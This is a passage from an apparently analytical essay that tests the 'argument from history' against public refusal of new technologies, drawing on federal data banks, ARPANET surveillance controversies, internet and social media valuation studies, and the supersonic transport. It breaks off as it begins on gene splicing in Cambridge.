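After several more years of inquiries, Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which set rules for federal agencies' files on individuals. Holt, following the historian Margaret O'Mara, complains that the laws of the period gave people a right to know what federal databases held but did not address whether the government should have gathered it. Congress remained wary of a central file. When it amended the act in 1988 to regulate computer matching, it added that nothing in the law authorized a national data bank combining information on individuals.

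In 1974 a planned computer network met the same resistance. The General Services Administration, which supplies federal agencies with offices and equipment, had been planning since 1972 to give them affordable computing through a national network called FEDNET. The project failed after members of Congress and the White House budget office objected. Vice President Gerald Ford said that privacy protection was not yet good enough to stop officials from using FEDNET to probe into people's lives. The Washington Post reported that the agency's officials said they were astonished by the objections, much as Dunn had eight years earlier.

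FEDNET makes it easier to believe that politicians might have stopped the ARPANET if they had paid attention to it in time. But Ford complained that legal protection had not caught up, which is a reason to wait. FEDNET was also meant for agencies that held files on millions of citizens, whereas the Pentagon presented the ARPANET as a tool for researchers, so a legislator could consistently have opposed FEDNET and funded the ARPANET.

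Neither refusal did much to slow the collection of data. A Senate study that began in 1971 found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. Gallagher complained in 1970 that agencies had gone ahead with "slightly less ambitious versions" of the center he had stopped. The Census Bureau kept using other agencies' records, as it had since the 1950s. In 1982 it saved nearly $70 million by taking data on small businesses from existing records instead of mailing four million questionnaires. The government thus got some of the promised efficiency without the center, though researchers may have lost something when it was stopped.

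Holt calls the defeat of the center a "pyrrhic victory" because private companies filled the gap and became the main keepers of Americans' data. The center's defeat probably did not cause this. According to Levine, banks, credit bureaus and airlines were already computerizing their records in the 1960s, and in 1964, a year before the Ruggles report, American Airlines' booking system was gathering detailed information on where people traveled. A federal center for statisticians is unlikely to have stopped them. Holt and O'Mara are more convincing when they say that lawmakers restrained the government and left industry alone. If they are right, the refusal was too narrow to protect privacy, which is a different fault from the one attributed to the public in the argument from history.

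### The ARPANET's first critics

Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist who helped build the ARPANET, was one of the first people to doubt its usefulness. In the summer of 1968 he was working at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a small firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and took home a request for bids from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA. The agency wanted to connect computers at different sites so that they could exchange data and files. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997), Ornstein returned the papers a day or two later and told his boss that he supposed the firm could build it, "but I can't see what one would want such a thing for." The firm bid anyway, won, and built a network that at first had four computers.

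Ornstein has since laughed at the remark. Like the early engineers' doubts about the commercial value of airplanes, it was not a call for a ban. But it shows how little anyone could have told voters in 1968 about what they would be voting on. Even after the experiment succeeded, the completion report by Bolt Beranek and Newman said that people might not understand its full impact for many years.

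Students at Harvard and MIT objected on other grounds. In 1969 professors at the two universities proposed the Cambridge Project, or Project CAM, to develop computer methods for the social sciences with Defense Department money. A protest pamphlet, *Project CAM Exposed*, put the cost at $7.69 million over five years and told readers there was "still time to stop it". The professors proposed to use data that included surveys of peasant attitudes, interviews with Viet Cong, and information on youth movements.

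The pamphlet attacks the planned ARPA network by name. It says a terminal in the Pentagon would give officials access to data banks at about a dozen institutions. In its example, students rebel in Chile, and an official searches a list of surveys and finds that a Berkeley professor has one on Chilean students. The official telephones Berkeley and has an analysis to act on within about four hours. The pamphlet says officials had reputedly thrown most such research in the wastebasket before. A fast network would make it usable, and the protesters expected the government to use the research to suppress popular movements abroad and manipulate people at home. They compared the project to the "national data archive", which would do the same with criminal and tax records.

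In hindsight, the protesters' reasoning is impressive. They understood the network's usefulness better than Ornstein did, and they opposed it because it was useful. According to the argument from history, people refuse new technologies out of ignorance, but here the best-informed critics were also among the most hostile. However, the protesters were a small group on two campuses, and they were trying to stop one military research project. Cancelling it would have removed one user from the ARPANET and left the rest of the network in place.

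They did not succeed. The defense money made the project a political target in the fall of 1969, but two years later *Social Science for Social Control?* (Lennihan, 1971) found it still running on $1.5 million a year from the Pentagon. Most people who remembered the controversy did not know the project still existed.

### The Army's files and the 1975 hearings

The ARPANET first attracted wide attention because of a scandal over Army spying. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence instructor, revealed that the Army was keeping files on political activists across the country, including people who had never broken a law. The Army promised to destroy the files. That October *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970), in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the Army still had 375 copies of a two-volume encyclopedia of dissent, although it said it had dismantled its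 computer file at Fort Holabird in Maryland. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina held hearings in 1971, and his subcommittee confirmed that the Army had monitored "virtually all political protest in the United States".

On June 2, 1975, Ford Rowan of NBC News told viewers that the files had survived and that the Pentagon had used a new computer network to copy and distribute them. Two days later he said that at least some of the files were in a National Security Agency computer in Maryland in January 1972, and that they had gone from there to MIT over a Defense Department network. He also made the much broader claim that a secret network let officials at the White House, the CIA and the Pentagon call up FBI and Treasury files on five million Americans.

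Nelson Navarree, a computer specialist at the University of Michigan, did not believe that the files had been sent over the ARPANET. He told The Michigan Daily (1975) that the network was practically public, that anyone could connect to it from home, and that the Pentagon had separate networks for secret material. A student who had used the ARPANET said that anyone could get on with just the phone number. This openness was a fair reason to doubt that spies would choose the network, but careless people could still have sent the files over it.

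On June 3, David Cooke, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee that the government had destroyed its files. According to a congressional aide quoted in The Michigan Daily's *Computer expert says network couldn't store, secret records* (1975), he then conceded under questioning that before 1971 the department had passed information through other agencies and universities, and that the agencies might still have copies. Later that month, Senator John Tunney of California held three days of hearings on surveillance technology. Cooke testified there that, according to MIT and ARPA, "no transmission of civil disturbance data over ARPANET was ever authorized" and there was no evidence that any had occurred. He added that no intelligence agency had a computer connected to the network.

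That last statement appears to have been wrong. Levine cites an official ARPANET map from the same month that lists a connection at the National Security Agency. The record also supports the charge that the Army kept files it had promised to destroy. Ervin's subcommittee had found several cases in which the Army was late in carrying out orders to destroy files, or never carried them out.

The evidence that the files traveled over the ARPANET is good but incomplete. MIT's student newspaper reported the transfer in April 1975, before NBC did, and the trade paper Computerworld reported it shortly afterwards. Richard Ferguson, an MIT computer technician, said on NBC that he had seen that the data recorded people's names, occupations and politics, and that MIT had fired him for objecting. But Ferguson was the only source willing to be named, and the three news organizations may have relied on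 some of the same people. Rowan's claim about push-button access to FBI files also rested on unnamed sources. Rowan later wrote that his sources had stressed that the system did no spying itself and used files collected elsewhere to develop models for predicting unrest. Levine, a fierce critic of the internet's military origins, therefore goes too far in saying there was "no doubt" that the Pentagon was using the ARPANET to monitor domestic politics.

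This was when the public was most likely to turn against the ARPANET. Vietnam and Watergate had destroyed much of people's trust in the government, and network television had just reported that the military was using the ARPANET to spy on them. R Street Institute's *Washington Monthly was warning about domestic digital surveillance…40 years ago* quotes a December passage in which the Washington Monthly wrote that civil libertarians were still haunted by the question of whether the ARPANET could serve domestic intelligence.

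Yet Levine describes no proposal in Congress to close the network. Ervin had earlier introduced a bill to outlaw military surveillance of civilians, but it did not pass. By 1975 he had retired, and he told The Michigan Daily that the new privacy law might prevent another such program, though it exempted the FBI and the CIA. A few weeks after Cooke's testimony, the Pentagon moved the ARPANET from its research agency to the Defense Communications Agency, which ran military communications. Congress might have been harsher if it had believed all of NBC's story. Legislators had good reason to be angry, but they focused on the files and the spying rather than the network.

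Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT, gave some of the strongest warnings at Tunney's hearings. He testified that information technology was giving vastly more power to governments and private interests with the resources to use it, and that the innocent pursuit of efficiency could create an "information tyranny". He had been saying so since at least May 1971, when Computers and Automation (1971) published his article. Both he and Baran were experts who wanted stronger safeguards, though Wiesner looked to the law for them and Baran had looked to the computer industry. On privacy, the worried public and some of the leading technologists largely agreed.

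### What the surveys asked

Surveys from the early 1970s found that Americans approved of computers but also worried about them. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), published in the journal Computer, reported both views from a national survey. When the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and Time magazine asked people in 1971 whether "computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number", 54 percent agreed and 40 percent disagreed.

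Four years later Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, put the same statement to its own respondents in its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Only 37 percent of adults agreed, and 50 percent disagreed. The magazine took this as a shift in public attitudes, but the people it reached may have been friendlier to computers than the country as a whole. Young people, whom the 1971 survey had left out, were gloomier than the adults, with 40 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing.

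In the later survey, 92 percent of adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost exactly the same share as in 1971. This is a problem for the view that people can accept or reject a technology through what they buy. Hardly anyone owned a computer in 1971, but nearly everyone felt affected by the computers that banks, employers and government offices had bought.

Public concern about computers persisted as they became more familiar. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study, cited a 1970 survey in which North Americans saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". About a decade later, the Australians were very concerned about losing jobs to computers and about the control computers could have over their lives. The study warned that such attitudes could hinder the spread of computers if they were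 typical of other countries.

None of these results is close to a vote on a network, because the surveys asked about the effects of computers, such as whether they would improve health care or whether designers could make them protect private data. Someone who thought that computers treated people as numbers might still have wanted the bank to keep using one. The 54 percent in 1971 would have worried anyone who had to win a referendum on computers, but it is weak evidence of how such a referendum would have gone, and even weaker evidence of how people would have voted on a research network that most respondents had never heard of.

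### Congress opens the network to business

Elected representatives eventually decided to let the internet grow. By the late 1980s the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, was running NSFNET, which connected universities and served as the internet's main trunk line in the United States. NSFNET's rules limited commercial activity. According to *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet* (Morris, 2026), Congress changed the foundation's legal powers in 1992 to allow "additional purposes" beyond research. Three years later the foundation shut down NSFNET, private networks took over, and the limits on commerce ended.

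Morris defends the commercial internet against critics who say that nobody asked for it. He describes the 1992 change as a high-level choice by elected representatives to move the internet out of government and academic control. That description is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that nonexperts can be relied on to reject new technologies. But as with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the technology already worked and had users who wanted more of it, so the 1992 change doesn't show how Congress would have voted on the ARPANET in 1969. Congress also didn't choose the social networks and online advertising that came later, and whether their users today endorse the result is a separate question.

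Even in 1992, Congress was partly catching up with what officials had already done. That March, William Schrader, the president of a competing network company, told a House subcommittee that the foundation no longer owned the fastest part of its network. It was buying service from ANS, a private company that the network's operators had set up, and had given ANS exclusive commercial access. Schrader had a business interest in the matter, but he also objected on democratic grounds that the privatization had happened "without public discussion or disclosure" and had stayed effectively hidden for a year.

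## Whether later benefits and wide use settle the question

After Congress opened the internet to business, billions of people came to use it. Defenders of the argument from history often treat such popularity as proof that refusing the internet, or the airplane, would have been a great loss. They tend to treat three claims as one: that the technology has done more good than harm, that people are now glad it exists, and that they agreed to it by using it. Each can be true without the others. An unconscious patient can benefit from antibiotics without agreeing to take them, and a smoker who buys a pack every day may wish that cigarettes had never existed.

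### Benefits and harms of aviation

Airlines carry close to five billion passengers a year. Planes carry roughly a third of world trade by value but less than one percent by weight, because air freight tends to be light, expensive or urgent, such as microchips and vaccines. Airliners have also become very safe. Crashes kill a few hundred people in a typical year, and flying is much safer than driving the same distance.

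Bombing is the largest harm aviation has caused. In the Second World War it killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and a similar number in Japan, including about 100,000 in Tokyo on one night in March 1945. Air forces have bombed cities in many wars since. Airliners cause harm too, producing about 2.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and leaving condensation trails that trap additional heat. Their noise disturbs millions of people who live near airports.

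Civil flying alone has very probably been worth it so far, since even a modest benefit per passenger adds up to an enormous one over billions of trips a year. The judgment is much harder once it includes bombers. There is no agreed way to weigh holidays and air freight against the lives of people killed in the bombing of Tokyo, who got nothing in return. But the Hague declarations were an attempt to forbid bombing without giving up flight, so someone can consistently believe that the airplane was a great benefit and that the public should have vetoed the bomber. The effect on the climate also can't be fully counted yet, because carbon dioxide from today's flights will keep warming the planet for centuries, including for people who have never flown.

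### Putting a price on the internet

Economists have tried to measure the benefits of the internet by asking people how much money they would want for giving up parts of it. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures these benefits poorly because it mostly counts what people pay for. When a free online encyclopedia replaces expensive printed volumes, GDP falls even though readers benefit.

For *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. They offered each person a sum between $5 and $100, chosen at random, to stop using Facebook for a month. Respondents knew the researchers might hold them to their answer and pay them, which gave them a reason to be honest. According to Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, about 400 people took the deal, for a total of $20,000. Across all countries, 81 percent of those offered $5 turned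 it down, as did 24 percent of those offered $100. The median value, at which half would accept and half refuse, was $31 a month. It ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

The researchers then valued nine other services relative to Facebook. They showed people short lists and asked which item they valued most and which least. Google Search ranked highest, above meeting friends in person. If people's choices implied that losing a service would hurt three times as much as losing Facebook, the researchers assigned it three times Facebook's dollar value. By this method, the ten services were worth $2.52 trillion a year to Facebook users in the 13 countries, or about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP. Poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes. Five of the eight authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research, and the sample excluded anyone who had already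 chosen not to use Facebook.

Preliminary American results are larger still. Brynjolfsson puts the value of 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, about 18 percent of average income. Yet MIT Sloan reported that in a 2019 study by some of the same researchers, the median user wanted $17,530 a year to give up search engines alone. The studies used different samples and methods, but a gap this wide suggests that readers can infer from the estimates that people value these services highly, but not how highly.

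Averages can also be misleading. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, which applies the method to chatbots, found in March 2026 that Americans wanted a mean of $124.50 a month to give them up, but a median of $11.40. A few very attached users account for most of a total like that. The median had been $3.40 in July 2025, so the price of giving up a technology can more than triple in eight months as it improves and people come to rely on it.

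None of these totals subtracts the harm that online services do. Americans reported losing more than $16 billion to internet crime in 2024, and nobody has a good estimate of the monetary value of lost privacy. Brynjolfsson has started to classify the hidden harms of free services by whether they fall on the user or on society, and by how soon they occur. He cites one estimate that lack of self-control causes 31 percent of social media use. Even so, the benefits of search, email and maps are so large and widespread that the internet as a whole has very likely done more good than harm. This is much less clear for social media, partly because the usual way of measuring its benefit leaves out an important harm.

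### How people can use a product and wish it did not exist

Suppose a student would be happiest if a certain app did not exist, and call her well-being in that world zero. If all her classmates use the app and she does not, she misses jokes, plans and gossip, and her well-being falls to −10. If she joins, it is −4, so she joins. A researcher who asks how much she would have to be paid to quit alone gets an answer of 6 and records the app as a benefit worth 6 to her. But she would pay up to 4 to have everyone quit, herself included.

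Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's well-being when they use a free product and a share *X* of other people use it too, and *u*(0, *X*) their well-being when they don't use it but the others do. The standard measure of benefit is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). This works for a hairbrush, because someone without one is no worse off when other people brush their hair. With social media, *u*(0, *X*) may be negative, in which case the standard measure counts relief from being left out as a benefit of the product. To learn whether people gain from the product's existence, researchers have to compare *u*(1, *X*) with *u*(0, 0), a person's well-being when nobody uses it. A person is in a trap if they would rather use the product than be the only one without it, but would be better off if nobody had it.

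To look for such traps, the researchers ran an experiment in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users three things:

1. How much they would want for deactivating their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on.
2. How much they would want if the researchers were also paying the other participating students at their university to deactivate.
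3. Whether they would pay, or want payment, to have all the participating students deactivate, themselves included.

Students who did not use the platform answered only the last question. As in the Facebook study, real money was at stake, though the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarize the results:

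| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users' average price for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users' average price when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay, on average, for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same average with nonusers included | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Users who say they prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

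By the standard measure, Instagram and TikTok clearly benefit their users, but the average user is worse off with them than if everybody quit. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out, named by 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok. The researchers also asked about map apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends. Only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without them, so the negative results for social media do not seem to come from a general dislike of phones or from how the questions were asked.

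These results call for caution. Among TikTok users, 60 percent would pay for four weeks without the app on their campus, but only 33 percent say they want a world without it, perhaps because the campus break is a much smaller change. More Instagram users say they want a world without Instagram than would pay for the campus break, which is harder to explain. The Instagram results for nonusers come from just 25 people. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) also reported that only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who declined, 42 percent did not want to be without their account while their friends were still on it. Those students may have loved Instagram or been the most trapped by it, so it is hard to tell how their absence affects the result. Some of the researchers have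 since founded a company that helps groups take time away from social media together.

Even with these limits, the experiment is a serious problem for the Foundation for Economic Education's view that purchases are the best vote on a technology. The student in the example can delete the app, but only a collective decision can return her to a campus where nobody has it. Parents are in a similar position. In a Harris Poll survey, 39 percent of parents who had given their child a smartphone wished they had not, but felt they had to because so many of the child's friends had one.

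The Instagram figures also show that a collective decision could go either way. The average user would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46 percent of users would pay anything. If users voted on a four-week shutdown according to these valuations, it could well fail, because every vote counts equally no matter how much the voter cares. It would also be rash to treat every trap as grounds for a ban. In the 2023 draft, for example, 44 percent of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex preferred a world without them. The researchers do not recommend banning social media for adults, because many users benefit from it.

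Bombers fit the description of a trap better than airliners do. A government may buy bombers only because its neighbors have them, and wish that nobody had any. Several of the governments that met at Geneva in 1932 were in roughly this position. A family that flies to the seaside, by contrast, would usually still want to go if nobody else did.

### Whether people now wish the internet away

In May 2025 BSI, the UK's national standards body, published a survey of 1,293 Britons aged 16 to 21. BSI's *Half of young people want to grow up in a world without* (2025) reports that 47 percent would prefer to be young without the internet, and that 68 percent felt worse about themselves after spending time online. The full report, BSI's *Supporting a safe and secure world for adolescents* (2025), found that 52 percent of young women and 40 percent of young men would prefer to be young without the internet.

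The 47 percent figure is hard to take literally. In the same survey, only 27 percent said they would rather social media did not exist, even though a world without the internet would have no social media. The question was about being young, and someone may want an offline childhood but still want online banking as an adult. Respondents may also have felt nostalgia for a time they never knew.

An American poll with blunter wording got a very different result. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a leading critic of children's use of social media, and Will Johnson, the chief executive of the Harris Poll, describe it in The Salt Lake Tribune's *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (2024). They asked 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27 whether they wished that various products had never been invented. Only 17 percent said yes for the internet and 21 percent for the smartphone, compared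 with 34 percent for Instagram, 47 percent for TikTok and 50 percent for X. More than half said social media had benefited them personally, but 60 percent said it was bad for society.

Most young Americans seem glad to have the internet but are much less sure about some of what companies have built on it. This supports the claim that, by their own standards, rejecting the internet entirely would have been a mistake. It gives little support to a company that defends its own platform by citing the good the internet has done.

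### Whether using the internet means asking for it

Morris wrote his defense of the commercial internet in reply to "We Didn't Ask for This Internet", a podcast in which the journalist Ezra Klein talked with the lawyer Tim Wu and the writer Cory Doctorow. By his account, they blamed today's internet for surveillance, manipulation and fraud, and for squeezing creators and dehumanizing work. Morris answers that society never collectively asked for any particular internet, beyond Congress's choice in 1992. If asking means choosing through behavior, he argues, then today's internet is "quite literally, what we asked for".

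The podcast's title is a weak complaint by itself, because nobody asked for the bicycle either, and people took to it once they saw one. The complaint would be serious if there were evidence that people could not reasonably say no, or that they said yes to something else.

Morris relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. But choices show only what people want given the available options, and when everyone else is already on a platform, a world without it is not one of those options. Bursztyn and colleagues explicitly reject the inference that people want a product to exist because they use it. The students they studied had chosen TikTok in Morris's sense, yet the average user among them would have paid to make it go away.

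The terms also change after people have agreed to them. Anil Dash, a technologist who has written terms of service, says they generally let the company alter them at any time. In *The Internet of Consent*, Dash (2025) recalls that Facebook repeatedly changed its privacy settings in its first five years, until nearly everything that had been visible only to friends was visible to the whole internet. People who joined at the start did not agree to that by joining. They may have put up with it later, but by then their friends and photographs were all on Facebook.

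Dash goes too far in writing that consent "doesn't exist on the modern internet". People who pay for a film service know roughly what they are getting and can cancel it. Use can amount to consent when users understand the product, can easily leave, and bear the risks themselves. The last condition matters most for a public veto, since passengers cannot consent on behalf of the people they fly over.

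Morris has a stronger case when he defends particular features of the internet. Strangers can trade online because of inventions such as the encryption behind the padlock in a browser and the seller ratings that eBay introduced in 1996. He also argues that websites could hardly have fought spam and automated attacks without tools that make money from user data or otherwise exploit it. That is partly true, since a site has to learn something about its visitors to tell people from bots. But that does not mean companies must also build advertising profiles of them, and the encryption he praises does not need such profiles. His examples make a good case for an internet with commerce and security, which is close to the part that few people in the Harris survey regretted, but a much weaker case for the rest of it.

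### What refusal would have led to

Morris's best question is what the critics think we would have had instead. Did they want a network designed by the government, or one closed to commerce? He is right that they should answer, and so should people who use the argument from history, because the loss from a refusal is the difference between what happened and what would have happened after the refusal. People who use that argument usually assume that a veto would have left the world without airplanes or computer networks forever.

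**Permanent loss** would have been the worst outcome, since the world would have lost all the technology's benefits, along with its harms. But every country able to build the technology would have had to refuse it, and each generation would have had to refuse it again. That is hard to imagine for the airplane. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, while the Wrights were keeping their machine out of sight, and French builders were close behind. It is nearly as hard to imagine for computer networks. In the 1960s Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently worked out packet switching, which the ARPANET used to send messages in small blocks.

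Even for a permanent loss, the dollar figures above would be a poor estimate. People who want $17,530 to go without search engines live in a world where phone books have been thrown out and many travel agencies have closed. If search engines had never existed, those would still be around, and other inventions might have done part of the job. The value of a single platform also depends on the alternatives. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone had to leave TikTok at once than if they left by themselves, because their friends would be moving too. But people who had never seen a search engine would not know what they were missing, so their contentment would not prove that they had lost little.

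A public that temporarily refuses a technology loses some years of its benefits, and how many depends on how quickly it catches up after adopting the technology. It may also avoid some early harm.

If the United States alone had refused the airplane in 1903, Americans could have bought French ones a few years later. They would have lost an industry and perhaps a military advantage, but the world as a whole would have lost little. The refusal would also have achieved less, because other countries would still have built bombers. American money and universities mattered more to the internet, so an American refusal might have delayed it longer, but nobody can say how much longer.

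Refusing the internet might even have been a gain if it had led to a different design. In the early 1980s, France's state telephone company began giving households small terminals for a network called Minitel. People used it to look up phone numbers, book train tickets and exchange messages. They paid for many services through their phone bill, so those services needed advertising less. Most Americans did not get anything similar until the 1990s. Minitel then fell behind the more open internet and closed in 2012, which supports Morris's view. But Minitel shows that a country without the American internet would still have had online services. The safeguards that Paul Baran described to Congress in 1966 are another example of a different design, since building them in would have changed the network without stopping it.

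If the public rejects a design feature rather than a whole technology, how much users lose depends on the feature. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look at features that make it more painful to stay off a platform, such as TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. Banning that feature would take very little from users. Young people seem to prefer design changes to outright bans. In Haidt and Johnson's survey, 36 percent supported banning social media for children under 16, while 69 percent wanted a law requiring companies to offer minors a safer version.

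## Technologies the public did refuse or restrict, and what followed

Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, a Massachusetts city paused gene-splicing experiments, and Austrians voted against a nuclear power plant that was ready to run. The consequences of these refusals are on record, but nobody can observe what would have followed a refusal of the airplane or the internet, because no public ever held a veto over either. These refusals are therefore a better test of the argument's third premise, that the airplane and the internet are typical of new technologies.

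### The selection effect

People cite the airplane and the internet because they succeeded. Judging a rule by cases remembered for turning out well introduces selection bias, and an invented example shows how badly this can mislead.

Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, 60 of which would do more good than harm. The public opposes 10 of the 60 good ones and 30 of the 40 bad ones. With a veto, it would refuse 40 technologies, and 10 of those refusals, or 25 percent, would be mistakes. Now suppose a critic of vetoes, writing a century later, lists the inventions everyone is glad to have and looks up what people first thought of them. The list includes only good technologies, so every case of opposition the critic finds is a mistake. The public's opposition would seem wrong 100 percent of the time, even if the public had opposed all 40 bad technologies.

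The public was right to fear leaded gasoline, and the experts who cleared it were wrong. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery that made a lead additive for gasoline. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel, and the makers suspended sales. In 1926 a committee of experts working for the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Lead from car exhaust then harmed children's brains around the world for decades. But choosing only inventions that turned out badly is as unfair a test of the public's judgment as choosing only successes like the airplane, so this case alone proves little.

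Supporters of public involvement also choose which cases to cite. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, discusses a book by Verity Harding that uses the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet to argue that citizens can shape artificial intelligence. The essay calls these "curious examples" because private interests now drive space exploration and the open internet has made surveillance easier. It suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control.

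A fairer test would start from occasions when the public could have refused a technology, whatever the outcome. The cases below come closer to that, though they are famous partly because people fought over them.

### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. The boom follows the plane along its route, so a supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would disturb people in a strip dozens of miles wide across the country. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping develop a supersonic transport, or SST. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then had to find out how much booming Americans would put up with.

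The FAA chose Oklahoma City, where one in four jobs was in aircraft manufacturing. According to Slate (2014), the agency did not ask the residents or their elected officials, though the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week. Some city council members wanted to condemn the tests, but the mayor helped block the move, Time reported, and the city's two newspapers ran eleven editorials scolding people for complaining.

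From February to July 1964, jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) describes a survey of residents conducted alongside the flights. Interviewers spoke to a representative sample of almost 3,000 adults three times each. They presented the interview as a general survey about life in the area, and most people brought up the booms before the interviewer did.

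| | First 11 weeks | Next 8 weeks | Last 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average boom under the flight path | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Residents seriously annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Residents who felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Residents who could learn to live with eight booms a day | over 90% | 81% | 73% |

By the end, about 27 percent said they could not live with the booms. Borsky attributed the growing annoyance mainly to louder booms and partly to people getting tired of them.

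If Oklahoma City had voted on the survey's last question, residents would have accepted the booms by a wide margin, which is evidence against the idea that the public refuses new technology by reflex. But "could learn to live with" is a weak form of approval, and many residents may have been resigned, since only 14 percent thought that complaining had a good chance of changing anything. The test also included no booms at night. And if 27 percent of the people living under a national network of supersonic routes could not learn to live with the booms, that would be many millions of people.

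The survey gives some support to the view that ignorance increases opposition. More than 40 percent of residents believed that the booms had damaged their homes, while instruments in the FAA's test houses recorded no significant damage. Borsky compared residents who thought the SST essential, the local booms necessary and the damage imaginary with those who thought the opposite on all three. At the end of the tests, 92 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second could accept the booms. Yet a quarter of even the first group was seriously annoyed, so ignorance does not explain all of the annoyance.

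Congress, unlike Oklahoma City, had the power to refuse the SST. By 1971 the government had spent close to a billion dollars on it. Opponents objected to sonic booms, noise around airports, possible damage to the ozone layer, and making taxpayers subsidize fast travel for the rich. That March the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed 51 to 46. Boeing could still have finished the plane with private money, but nobody provided it, so the SST would probably also have failed the market test that the Foundation for Economic Education prefers to voting.

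Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. Because an agency made the decision, it was at most an indirect public veto, but the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to "significant public backlash" from people who had experienced the test booms. In 1973 the agency explained that its aim was to protect people from booms, not to limit speed. Researchers could not yet name an acceptable level of boom, so the agency prohibited any boom. It added that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible, and it let companies apply for permission to run tests.

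Refusing to pay for the SST looks wise in hindsight. Britain and France built their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, which shows roughly what Americans gave up. Airlines flew only 14 of them, and the two governments never recovered the development costs. The American ban was partly to blame, because it limited Concorde to routes over the ocean. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy the plane in January 1973, shortly before the FAA issued its rule, but they knew the rule was probably coming. The Soviet Tu-144 is a cleaner comparison, because people living under its flight paths had no say. It carried passengers overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata for about seven months in 1977 and 1978 before the airline gave up on it.

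The overland ban is harder to judge. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, that the FAA should have limited noise instead of speed. Even a quieter plane could not fly over the United States at supersonic speed, so companies had little reason to design one. The government now accepts part of this argument. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The agency's administrator signed a proposed rule on June 30, 2026, according to AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026).

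Under the proposal, a plane could fly supersonically over land if its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fifteenth of the average boom in the last weeks of the Oklahoma City tests. Pilots can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air higher up, which bends shock waves upward. In the right weather, if a plane flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves curve away before they reach anyone. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

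The public could comment on the proposal until August 17, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and a bill on the subject was still before Congress that month. The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one, on noise during takeoff, landing and cruise, by mid-2027. Before publishing the proposal, the agency held eight listening sessions, all with manufacturers and trade associations.

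If the rule takes effect in this form, it will remove the speed limit and keep nearly all of the protection from sonic booms. The public of the 1960s would then have been right about the harm, while the FAA's remedy was broader than it eventually needed to be. Nobody knows how much was lost because of that extra breadth. The FAA quantifies only about $2.4 million in savings, all from processing fewer applications for special flights, and does not estimate the value of faster travel.

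### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA, or gene splicing. In 1974 many of them agreed to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous. The next year they met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could continue safely. The public had very little input, according to The Conversation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the results into guidelines, which ranked laboratories from P1, with the lightest safety measures, to P4, with the strictest.

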